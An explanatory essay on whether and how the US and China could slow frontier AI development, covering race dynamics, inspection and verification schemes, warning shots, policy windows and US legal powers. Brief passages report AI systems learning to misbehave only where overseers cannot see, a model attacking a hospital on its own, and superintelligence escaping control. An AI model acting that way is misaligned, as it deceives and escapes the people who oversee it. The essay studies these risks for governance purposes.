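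Two philosophers wrote in 2025 that China wasn't clearly racing to AGI. Astral Codex Ten similarly describes China's strategy as staying a year or two behind in models while putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) also finds that the word "race" obscures the differences between the two countries' goals. But a follower can change its plans if it sees the leader racing for domination, which is one reason the philosophers give for not starting a race.

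Getting ahead is also dangerous, because a rival government that expects to lose everything might attack first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests that the United States could promise never to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. The promise would be hard to believe, because a government's good behaviour today is weak evidence of how it would act with overwhelming power, and a new president might want different things. Patell and Guest think it could still help if rivals doubt that domination is possible or that the United States wants it, because a little reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack.

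Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a harsher way to hold rivals back, which they call mutually assured AI malfunction. Each country would threaten to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could buy time but couldn't stop progress permanently, because chips and methods would keep improving until nobody needed a large, vulnerable data centre. If cyberattacks stopped working, countries would have to threaten missile strikes instead.

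### What the two countries would have to check

Under an agreement to slow down, each government would need to know what the other's declared labs were doing and whether the other had any undeclared ones. A limit on the size of training runs is easier to check than a ban on AI systems that do AI research, since large runs need many chips in one network. To check the ban, inspectors have to see what the chips are being used for.

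Sceptics say a deal has to wait for years of research because the technology to monitor it isn't ready. They argue that governments would accept monitoring devices only if the devices didn't leak trade secrets, and that a determined state could defeat the present ones by faking workloads, extracting their secret keys or flipping bits with a laser.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that human inspectors could verify a slowdown. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside both countries' frontier AI companies. They could question staff, examine the hardware and read internal messages, code, work logs and records of chip use, but not change anything. Most AI companies already keep such logs, and AI agents could search them for violations. To prevent automated AI research from accelerating out of control, inspectors would check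 the jobs that use the most computing power and limit how long AI agents may work unsupervised. They could also block a model if its last stage of training had made it too capable.

To find hidden projects, the two governments would get production and sales records from the few companies that make advanced chips. They would compare the totals with the chips in declared data centres, then use satellite images and electricity data to look for gaps.

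One objection to inspections is that they would show China how American models work. The AI Frontiers commentary answers that secrets already leak when employees change jobs, publish research or sell information to spies. This may understate the risk, but if IFP is right that the American lead comes mainly from chips, inspectors could learn a good deal without ending that lead.

The comparison with nuclear arms control, which the commentary also makes, is weaker. American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades, but an inspector at an AI lab would have to judge whether an experiment was safety research or capability research, which auditors would struggle to do even in their own country. A rival's inspectors would also have a motive to invent violations. Inspection would probably work better for simple rules, such as a ban on large training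 runs, than for complicated ones.

Verification also doesn't punish countries that break an agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention severe economic sanctions as a starting point but admit that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement. The AI Frontiers commentary proposes export controls and sabotage as a fallback if a country refuses inspectors, but these measures bring back the dangers of deterrence.

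### How China has received the American calls

Beijing dismissed the calls for a slowdown in September as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook", TechRadar reports. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said such talk and "malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit".

Chinese experts quoted by Global Times, another state newspaper, saw the proposed slowdown as an attempt to contain their country. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said of American companies: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." The Russian state outlet Sputnik carried his remarks in *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026). State media select experts who agree with the government, but the suspicion had some basis. Amodei asked for a slowdown and, in the same essay, for tighter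 chip controls and action against distillation, so that democracies would keep as large a lead as possible. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the plan was for China to stay behind. Those measures may help the United States slow down alone, but they make it harder to persuade China to join.

Beijing can reject the American proposal and still take AI risk seriously. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, argues in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that it does, but that it won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Beijing has also slowed its companies before. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says in *China’s Mythos Moment* that in 2023 they held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote rules for generative AI. The tests that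 followed mostly concern political and social content, so they are weak evidence that Beijing worries about loss of control. But the government has the means to delay a model if it decides that one is dangerous.

### Where the US-China dialogue stands

After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, their governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) gives November as the deadline for the next exchange. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that the dialogue had begun. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). No public report seems to confirm that the November session took place.

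Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had also agreed that a human must be involved in any major military action. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

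None of these commitments limits how fast either country develops AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and two Chinese ministries objected. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead and that the presidents would meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

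The incident channel may be the most useful part so far, because a government that learns of a rival's accident better understands the danger it faces. But the channel would work only if both sides reported accidents that embarrassed them. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's policy on releasing models openly, but based on its handling of COVID-19, she expects Beijing to close itself off rather than share what happened.

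## How awareness of powerful AI can start a race as well as stop one

A government that learns of a serious AI accident might decide to slow development, or it might decide that its own side must be the first to control something so powerful. The government's reaction depends on whether officials recognise AI's power, its danger or both, and most people find the power easier to grasp.

In Cold Takes' *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, Holden Karnofsky describes how a warning about AI can encourage a race. Someone who wants to warn a friend has to start with how powerful AI could be, because the friend won't worry about a weak technology. But the friend may understand only that part, and try to help the right country or company build AI before the wrong one does. Karnofsky calls this the "competition" frame, as opposed to the "caution" frame, in which everyone could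 lose together.

He says he has seen this happen several times but gives no examples, so it's hard to tell how common it is. He worries most about national security officials, because he thinks the culture in government leads people to be preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries and pay less attention to dangers all countries share. Even so, he doesn't think warnings about AI have done more harm than good. He prefers warnings that AI could turn against the people who build it, since winning a race wouldn't protect them from that.

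### A valley between ignorance and full awareness

A similar worry about governments leads to the argument for an "AGI awakeness valley of doom", in which the world becomes less safe and then safer as the US government wakes up to advanced AI. While officials hardly think about AGI, ordinary political pressures can still slow the industry. Once officials believe superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage over all others, they treat AI as a matter of national survival and try to beat China. The world is safest when they also understand that the AI itself could be the threat, because they then restrain it more firmly than an unaware government would.

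If this is correct, making a government aware of powerful AI could raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 40 percent with an unaware government, 60 percent with one in the valley and 20 percent with one beyond it. Making the government aware then lowers the risk only if it has a better than even chance of getting through the valley. If the risk with an unaware government is instead 25 percent, that chance has to be above about 88 percent.

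The argument treats several beliefs as a single level of awareness. But officials can learn about AI's power and its danger separately, and the valley exists only if they learn about the power first. Officials who learned about both at once might never enter it. The valley also requires them to believe in a decisive advantage, which Arbel and Tokson doubt. Even full awareness may not be enough to leave the valley. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, accepts that AI poses an existential risk and still wants the United States to speed up to stay ahead.

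Governments will notice AI's power even if people who worry about AI keep quiet around them, because companies advertise their products and rivals release new models. Silence would mostly keep officials from hearing about the danger, which would leave them in the valley for longer.

### Three routes to a slowdown

Public worry about ordinary harms could slow AI even if officials never think about superintelligence. Such worries have already held back nuclear power, human gene editing and, in Europe, genetically modified crops. With AI, the most likely source of worry is job losses, perhaps together with deepfakes and harm to children. A University of Zurich study of more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States offers some support for this. SciTechDaily's *Today’s AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025) reports that most of them worried far more about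 present harms than about distant catastrophes. But worried workers and parents might win restrictions only on the products that companies sell, while the companies kept building stronger models for internal use. A government that sees AI as a matter of survival could also override these concerns.

Leaders could instead come to fear AI itself. Even a little of this fear helped persuade Britain to set up its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and a lot of it could make a treaty with China possible. At levels in between, however, officials see China as the threat to their survival and restraint as surrender. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed even though both superpowers knew how destructive the bomb was.

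National security could also be a reason to slow down. A superintelligence built by anyone, including the US government, might escape control, provoke a rival into attacking or help a small group seize power. Officials who believed this would want to stop every such project, including their own. This is the only route to a slowdown inside the valley, and it's fragile. For example, the threat of mutual sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed works only if each country can find and disable the other's projects. Zvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, finds the proposal interesting if its assumptions hold. An official who thinks that American data centres are safe from attack, or that China has hidden ones, could use the same security argument for going faster.

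Governments have agreed to restraint on security grounds before. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against ballistic missiles. But by the 1980s the Reagan administration was promoting a large missile defence programme, so advocates of restraint may have to persuade governments more than once.

### The American reaction to DeepSeek's R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that appeared comparable to the best American ones and had reportedly cost far less to train. It gave the US government vivid evidence that a rival had powerful AI, but little new evidence that AI was dangerous. If the valley argument is right, this should have pushed the government towards racing.

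Much of the reaction to DeepSeek's release was to compete harder. On 27 January, as a sell-off wiped more than $1 trillion off US stocks, President Trump called the release a wake-up call and said American industry should be "laser-focused on competing to win". Meta reportedly set up four "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had done it, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would bring forward some releases (Nolan, 2025, *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech*). Lawmakers and technology companies asked for stronger controls on chip exports (Mintz, 2025, *DeepSeek's Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty*).

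David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, used R1 to defend the repeal of President Biden's AI safety rules. He said the rules had held American companies back while China imposed nothing similar. But Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, points out that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) calls this kind of reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Two weeks after the sell-off, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". In March, OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by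 2030". In May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which didn't become law. Its supporters said the United States would lose to China without it.

However, the timing suggests that R1 did not cause all this. Trump had repealed Biden's rules and announced Stargate, a privately funded $500 billion plan for AI data centres, before the sell-off. In From the New World's *How DC Missed DeepSeek*, a writer familiar with Washington recalls hearing no mention of the company there in 2024. After it became famous, the policy talking points were still export controls and infrastructure. Trump called cheaper AI "a positive" because American companies might avoid spending billions.

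The government didn't start a national project to build AGI either. A contributor to *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* argues that some American companies were racing to AGI but the United States wasn't, and that R1 didn't show that China was racing.

So R1 seems to have strengthened an existing race policy, and the companies changed their plans faster than the government did. This modestly supports the left half of the graph, where a government becomes less cautious as it recognizes how powerful AI is. R1 isn't evidence about the right half, because it didn't convince officials that AI itself was the threat.

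### Do people sleepwalk into disasters?

Officials may still recognise the danger once it becomes clear enough. Stefan Schubert (2016) argues in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* that forecasters often underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster they can see coming. He calls this sleepwalk bias. One of his examples is the Y2K bug, a fault in how older software stored dates that could have caused widespread failures in 2000 if programmers hadn't fixed it.

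Schubert gives two main causes: it's easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will respond to it, and forecasters confuse a prediction with a warning about what will happen if nobody acts. Suppose the chance of disaster is 50 percent if people do nothing and 10 percent if they respond, and they are 80 percent likely to respond. The correct forecast is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 10, or 18 percent. Someone who predicts 50 percent has given the warning instead. But people may respond only because they heard the higher number, in which case the prediction helps make itself false.

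Readers responded by listing disasters that people failed to prevent, including the First World War, the sinking of the Titanic and the 2008 financial crisis. Schubert replied that he wasn't claiming people always act in time, only that forecasters expect them to fail more often than they do. One reader suggested checking a representative sample of old predictions, which would be much better evidence than either list of examples.

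Schubert also lists five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely, and AI may meet all of them:

1. The catastrophe arrives too fast for people to react. In Gan's model, three quarters of the hazard at full speed falls in the last three months.
2. People can't easily observe whether it's coming. Schubert himself gives AGI as a possible example.
3. It's visible but less pressing than other concerns, especially to voters.
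4. Those who could prevent it are in conflict, or each would rather leave the work to others.
5. The problem is technically harder than it first seemed.

Sleepwalk bias is therefore a reason to moderate a pessimistic forecast about AI somewhat, but it is a weaker reason than it would be for a slow, visible problem that one government could solve.

### The pandemic as a practice run

A warning shot is a visible AI incident, short of catastrophe, that could change what decision-makers believe. Nate Soares of MIRI expects one to achieve little, citing COVID-19 as evidence, though many people hope it would alert governments to the danger.

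In early 2021, Soares advised people worried about AI to work on biological risk as practice, as he recounts in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022). One goal was a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more transmissible or more deadly. He thought this should be far easier than restraining AI, because the pandemic had killed huge numbers of people and cost trillions of dollars, while hardly anyone made money from the research. But he concludes that the campaign achieved "approximately nothing". If governments couldn't agree on that ban, he doesn't expect them to agree on restraining AI, which has enormous economic interests behind it and a danger that is harder to explain.

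He has some sympathy for the reply that sensible advisers will be more senior by the next crisis, but doubts that advisers have much influence. He argues that anyone who expects governments to wake up should explain why the voices of reason will be more effective in 2041 than they were in 2021.

Commenters objected that one case can't show that governments never respond. They cited the response to 11 September, work on Y2K, tracking of dangerous asteroids, and an American programme that helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. One commenter suggested that governments respond better when the harm is sudden, a response is ready and the decision-makers feel personally at risk. A defender of Soares answered that controlling AGI is harder than anything governments have managed, so matching their best past performance wouldn't be enough.

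Policy on the research itself has since tightened a little. In May 2025 Trump ordered a suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until new rules were ready. The order came more than five years after the pandemic began and wasn't a worldwide ban. If AI takeoff lasts 18 months, a response that slow would come too late, and relying on warning shots would fail.

### What later events could show

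Neither essay specifies which events would prove it wrong, but their arguments imply some tests. The table adds the valley argument, under which a warning shot could make matters worse.

| What follows a serious AI incident | Sleepwalk bias | Soares's argument | Valley argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several governments soon agree on binding limits on frontier research | Supports it | Strong evidence against it | Fits if officials blamed the AI itself |
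| Governments hold hearings and collect voluntary promises | Weak evidence against it | Supports it | Says little either way |
| Governments spend more and drop safety rules to beat a rival | Evidence against it | Supports it | Supports it |
| Companies slow down and governments do little | Supports it | Fits, since his doubts are mainly about governments | Says little either way |

Sleepwalk bias is a claim about forecasts, so the best test is to compare predictions with what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked experts when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. If governments repeatedly act earlier than experts predict, that supports Schubert. Soares doubts that governments will do enough to make AI safe, so a restriction on one release would be only weak evidence against his view.

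### Why recognition may come late

Early writers on AI safety often assumed there would be no warning shots, because an AI system would seem fine until it took over. *Preparing for a warning shot* considers that assumption weaker now, partly because AI abilities are so uneven that a system might visibly misbehave before it could take over. But people still have to agree that what they saw was a warning shot. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically enough to alarm some researchers. The essayist Gwern, quoted in a comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, said that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing terrible has happened yet when a warning shot occurs, so other people can call the event a minor bug.

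The essay explains that its writer grasped the importance of ChatGPT immediately because of years spent thinking about what such a system would mean. An official without that background might see only a clever product. The days after an incident are therefore important, because officials may keep believing the first convincing explanation they hear. If criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital, officials might blame the criminals and order better AI for defence. They are more likely to question the pace of development if a model attacks the hospital on its own.

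An incident can also change policy even if it isn't good evidence about catastrophe. Governments have sometimes reacted to nuclear accidents far more strongly than the measured harm justified. That makes a strong reaction to an AI incident more plausible, though the reaction may be poorly targeted.

Officials may also doubt the person warning them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, imagines a policymaker in 2025 hearing from an earnest young person with a PhD that something like a god will arrive in two years and that everyone will die unless the government acts now. When the warning comes from a company, officials may suspect that the company wants rules that keep out competitors, as the FTC's chairman did in 2026.

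Suppose an official puts the chance that AI is as dangerous as a company claims at 20 percent. The official expects the company to give the warning 90 percent of the time if the danger is real, and 60 percent of the time if it isn't, because the company could gain from regulation. The warning should then raise the official's estimate only to 27 percent. Shelving a profitable product would be more convincing. If the official expects the company to do so 60 percent of the time when the danger is real and 10 percent when it isn't, seeing it happen should raise the estimate from 20 to 60 percent.

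The strongest evidence that a model is dangerous may never leave the company that built it. The company's staff see how the model behaves months before release, but they also have the most to lose from a pause. Companies publicise what their models can do and have an incentive to keep near misses private, which is another reason governments may recognise AI's power before its danger.

Awareness of the danger can also fade. Karnofsky worries that after some alarming incidents, developers will train their systems to stop misbehaving and the incidents will become rare. People would then conclude that the problem was solved, when the systems had only learned to misbehave where nobody would notice.

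### When a belief meets a rival

A company leader who thinks there is a 30 percent chance of catastrophe and has a rival two months behind can stop for only two months before losing the lead. A leader who has no rivals and puts the chance at 2 percent could stop for years but sees no reason to. More evidence of danger could be enough to slow the leader without rivals. It would do much less to slow the worried leader, who needs a common rule or a reason to trust the rival. Removing the rival would let the worried leader slow down, but a monopolist whose estimate is below the thresholds in the calculation based on Gan's model would continue at full speed.

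*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models an extreme version of the worried leader's problem. Warning shots don't slow the race at all in that model, because each developer loses the same amount in a catastrophe whether it finishes first or second. In the earlier example, with a prize of 100 and a 30 percent chance of losing 300, winning was worth −20 and staying out −90. If an accident convinces everyone that the loss would be 3,000, the values fall to −830 and −900, and winning is still better by 70.

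An accident that raised the believed chance of catastrophe to 60 percent would only narrow the gap to 40. The paper's remedies therefore change the payoffs instead of the beliefs, by having developers share the winnings or face heavy liability for unsafe deployment.

This result assumes that the rival will race whatever anyone else does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm can hold back for as long as the other does, mutual restraint can become possible if the firms believe the hazard is higher. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contrasts its result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players decide before a race has begun and can sustain cooperation if the harm from misaligned AI would outweigh the advantage of being first. A warning strong enough to prevent a race could therefore be too weak to stop one already under way.

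Rivalry may also affect what leaders believe. A chief executive whose company would fail if it paused has a strong motive to accept the most reassuring explanation of an ambiguous test result. Ending competition would weaken that motive, but it would also remove the rivals who look for faults in the company's models and would gladly publicise them. A monopolist could therefore be less likely to learn of a danger, even though it could be freer to act on a warning.

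## What a pause needs besides agreement that the risk is real

Officials can agree that something is dangerous and still do nothing about it for years. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon concluded that a problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political moment have to coincide for a worry to become policy. The book draws on 247 interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy.

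These three develop largely independently of one another. Specialists may refine a proposal for years while no politician wants it, and a crisis may arrive when nobody has a proposal to offer. Kingdon calls the period when all three are present a policy window. It usually closes quickly, because officials lose office, turn to another crisis or feel that they have done enough. His theory explains past decisions better than it predicts new ones, since anyone can say after a proposal fails that the window was closed.

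The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events", which are sudden, rare and harmful, and which the public and officials learn about at about the same time. In *After Disaster* (1997), he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that an event changes policy more when an organised group is ready to use it. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later. Hurricanes led to less new policy, partly because few experts had organised to demand it.

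An AI incident that a company keeps secret can't be a focusing event, and a well-known one may change little if nobody has a draft law ready. Even the oil spill law, which followed years of earlier bills, took almost as long to pass as the takeoff period lasts in Gan's scenario.

### Five conditions

Applied to an AI pause, these theories suggest four conditions, and the technology itself adds a fifth:

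1. The people who can order a pause believe the danger is serious enough to act on.
2. They have an instrument ready, such as a law and an agency to apply it.
3. They can check whether developers comply.
4. The people who bear the costs can tolerate them. Otherwise they will block the pause or evade it.
5. Governments haven't yet lost control of the technology.

In Kingdon's account, proposals survive only if specialists think they would work and politicians think the public would accept them, so a pause needs a reliable way to check compliance and costs the public will tolerate. It also has to begin in time, a condition with no equivalent in his examples. A health reform that fails in one decade can come back in the next, but a government that waits too long to restrain AI might not get another chance.

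A short pause needs less than a long one. A company can stop a training run for six weeks without a law, and a government in an emergency might manage a pause of a few months with a crude order and some inspectors.

### Two attempts to restrain biology

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. One worry was that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. As far as anyone knows, researchers kept to this moratorium while it lasted. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace it with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976.

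A month after the Asilomar meeting, the Biological Weapons Convention came into force. The Soviet Union had helped draft it, but secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

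| Condition | DNA moratorium | Soviet Union under the convention |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | The scientists doing the work were worried about it | Leaders knew the weapons were dangerous and wanted them anyway |
| Instrument | A public request, then rules tied to research grants | A treaty |
| Checking | Few laboratories could do the work, and they published their results | Other countries had no right to inspect |
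| Cost of complying | Some months of delay, with no products to sell yet | Giving up a weapon that rivals might secretly keep |
| Control | No dangerous organism was known to have escaped | The weapons were in state laboratories, so the government could have stopped |

The Soviet case shows that a formal agreement and control of the technology aren't enough if a government doesn't want to comply and nobody can check whether it does. As in the DNA case, many of the people building frontier AI are worried. But AI companies do much of their research in secret, as the Soviet laboratories did, and they already have customers and investors. The biologists held back before there was a biotechnology industry to object. They also needed only a few months to write rules they trusted, whereas nobody knows how long alignment research will take.

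Two cases are too few to show how often restraint works. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also gave up radiological "death dust" weapons, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. People remember the weapons that were built, so they probably underestimate how often governments hold back. But many projects ended because of cost or political infighting, and fear of catastrophe played little part. Restraint was also easier when a technology would earn nothing until it was finished, whereas AI earns money while it is still being developed.

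### Broad concern and low priority

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre, in late September 2026. In the survey, 64 percent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Majorities of both parties chose "too fast", with 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans.

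These answers are about the present speed of development. A person can think it is too fast and still oppose a pause, or support one only if it requires no sacrifice. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. This doesn't help politicians who reject a slowdown because of China, but respondents rated the two goals separately, so we don't know which they would give up if they had to choose.

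Fewer people see a high risk of human extinction, the specific belief that would justify a pause, than of other harms from AI. In a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 33 percent saw a "high risk" of extinction from the growth of AI, compared with 73 percent for AI hacking secure computers and 65 percent for AI eliminating many jobs, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A pause on frontier training would do little to protect jobs that existing models can already take over.

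Priority is harder to measure than concern, because people can call everything important. In an October Gallup poll of registered voters, 50 percent called the economy extremely important to their vote, the same share as for healthcare, and 47 percent said so of the war in Iran, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*. These figures total 147 percent, so many voters gave more than one issue the top rating.

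Questions that force a choice are more informative. For Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), pollsters asked senior congressional staff, "What issues do you believe will be MOST important to Americans" as they voted in November. Staff could name three, and inflation and the cost of living got 93 percent, while AI and data centres together got 6 percent. The survey dates from the spring, before the summer's AI incidents, and it measures what staff think voters want. But these staff help decide which bills members of Congress spend time on.

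By autumn AI may have risen somewhat among voters' concerns. AI regulation ranked just after immigration and petrol prices in a September Emerson poll, according to UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues*. But EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that the economy and living costs still ranked well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey the day before the election.

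Neither party has won majority support for its approach to AI. In AP-NORC's survey, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well, and in July the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51 percent agreed with neither party's policies on it. A bill could therefore draw support from both parties, though these results also suggest that neither expects to win many votes by proposing one.

The public may feel most strongly about data centres. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans oppose building an AI data centre in their area, and 48 percent strongly oppose it. A ban on new data centres would be popular in many places and might slow AI, but it would also take chips away from safety research and customers. In Kingdon's terms, the public can create the political opportunity to act, but the people who have a proposal ready decide how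 it is used.

### What US law allows now

A president who wanted to impose a pause immediately would need to base it on an existing law. One of two laws that a critical reader of the AI Futures Project proposals considers is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president who declares an emergency restrict dealings that involve foreign interests. An American company training a model in Texas on its own chips doesn't clearly involve such interests. The Supreme Court also ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the act doesn't authorise tariffs, which the critical reader takes as a sign that courts would reject other new uses of it.

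The other candidate is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct materials and factories towards national defence. Congress wrote it to increase production, so using it to make data centres do less would be a new use of the law. It may be more useful for gathering information. President Biden's 2023 executive order used it to make companies report their largest training runs, but that requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order.

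An agency that finds a suitable law still has to write a rule. It publishes a draft, responds to public comments and publishes a final version, which accounts for the reader's estimate of 12 to 24 months. A judge can then suspend the rule while companies challenge it. Agencies also have less freedom to interpret old laws since the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in June 2024. Under that doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. LawAI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?*, written before the ruling, predicted that AI would be one of the areas where the change mattered most.

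On the timeline in Gan's scenario, if an agency started writing a rule on the day AI automated coding and took 12 months, the rule would arrive three months before the final stretch, which carries three quarters of the hazard. If the agency took 24 months, the rule would arrive six months after AI had surpassed the top human experts.

But the 12 to 24 months apply to an agency that writes an ordinary rule from scratch. Agencies can skip the comment period in an emergency if they have good cause. An agency with the right powers doesn't need a new rule. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after the second fatal crash, and didn't let it carry passengers again for 20 months. It could do this because Congress had long before given it power over every aircraft in the country, and it already had inspectors and engineers.

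So creating the power is the slow part, and it can be done before anyone wants to use it. Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which tightened company accounting rules, about eight months after the energy company Enron collapsed. An AI bill could pass as quickly after an incident if its supporters had already settled the details. Another reader of the AI Futures Project proposals argues for drafting it now for the same reason.

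The government can also act informally. It restricted the deployment of Claude Mythos, and one commenter describes a de facto policy, not based on any specific law, of blocking models that officials consider a security risk. Companies that depend on federal contracts and goodwill will often comply when an official calls with a request. Informal pressure is therefore the fastest route, but it lasts only as long as officials stay interested, and a company with enough at stake could challenge it in court.

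### Telling permitted work from forbidden work

According to IFP, a government can enforce a domestic limit without new technology by threatening companies with legal action. An agreement between countries is harder to enforce, because at present it would need large-scale inspections or data centres that are visibly switched off.

The kind of slowdown that is possible therefore depends on the quality of the checks. If inspectors can't distinguish a dangerous training run from an ordinary customer's work, they can only enforce a rule that stops both. IFP warns that without better tools, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. A total stop is also the most expensive option, so poor checks make a slowdown harder to tolerate.

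Engineers are working on better ways to verify compliance. A meter on a data centre's power supply might show whether the chips are training a model or serving customers. An inspector could rerun a small sample of the work to see if the results match what the owner declared. A trusted AI system could read confidential records, report only whether the owner had broken the agreement, and then erase its memory. None of these methods is mature, and by an optimistic count barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of verification.

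IFP proposes a consortium of government and industry to build a demonstration data centre and run a competition in which teams make mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected. It cites Project Vela, the US military research agency's programme to detect Soviet nuclear tests. The programme began in 1959, before there was a treaty to verify, and the agency launched the first Vela satellites within days of the Partial Test Ban Treaty taking effect in October 1963.

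### Who would pay

The costs of a pause fall mostly on a few companies and their investors, while the benefits are spread over everyone. Suppose a pause would cost three companies $10 billion each and be worth $500 to each of 340 million Americans. The public would gain $170 billion and the companies would lose $30 billion. But each company would have a strong reason to hire lobbyists to avoid losing $10 billion, while hardly anyone would spend a month campaigning for $500.

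Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects opposition to a pause to grow. As businesses, armies and individuals come to depend on AI, more of them will oppose anything that seems to threaten it. More investors will have put money into data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving. AI companies will have more money for lobbying and may use their own systems to influence public opinion. Barnett acknowledges that job losses or criminal use of AI could instead increase public support for a pause.

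A pause costs less if companies can keep selling what they already have. Barnett, who works at MIRI, would let people keep using existing models. IFP would have the government plan in advance how to move chips and researchers to other work while keeping the companies commercially viable. The government could also pay companies to do safety research on chips they would otherwise use for capability research. This gives the companies less reason to fight the pause, though it might look like a reward for having created the danger.

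### How governments could lose the option

Barnett asks whether governments that came to see frontier AI development as an unacceptable risk could still restrain it. He has in mind an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose, which would limit the size of training runs. He identifies 15 developments that would make restraint harder, and rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse, and five as almost impossible to reverse. The table lists some of the main ones.

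| What governments would lose | How it could happen | Could they get it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of where the chips are | Smuggling, secret stockpiles, sales to many small buyers | With difficulty |
| A training limit that works | Better methods make dangerous models cheaper to train | Almost impossible |
| Control over a dangerous model | A developer trains one, or someone steals or publishes it | Almost impossible |
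| Partners for an agreement | More countries reach the frontier, or the United States and China go to war | With difficulty |
| Independence from AI companies | The companies gain political influence | Yes |

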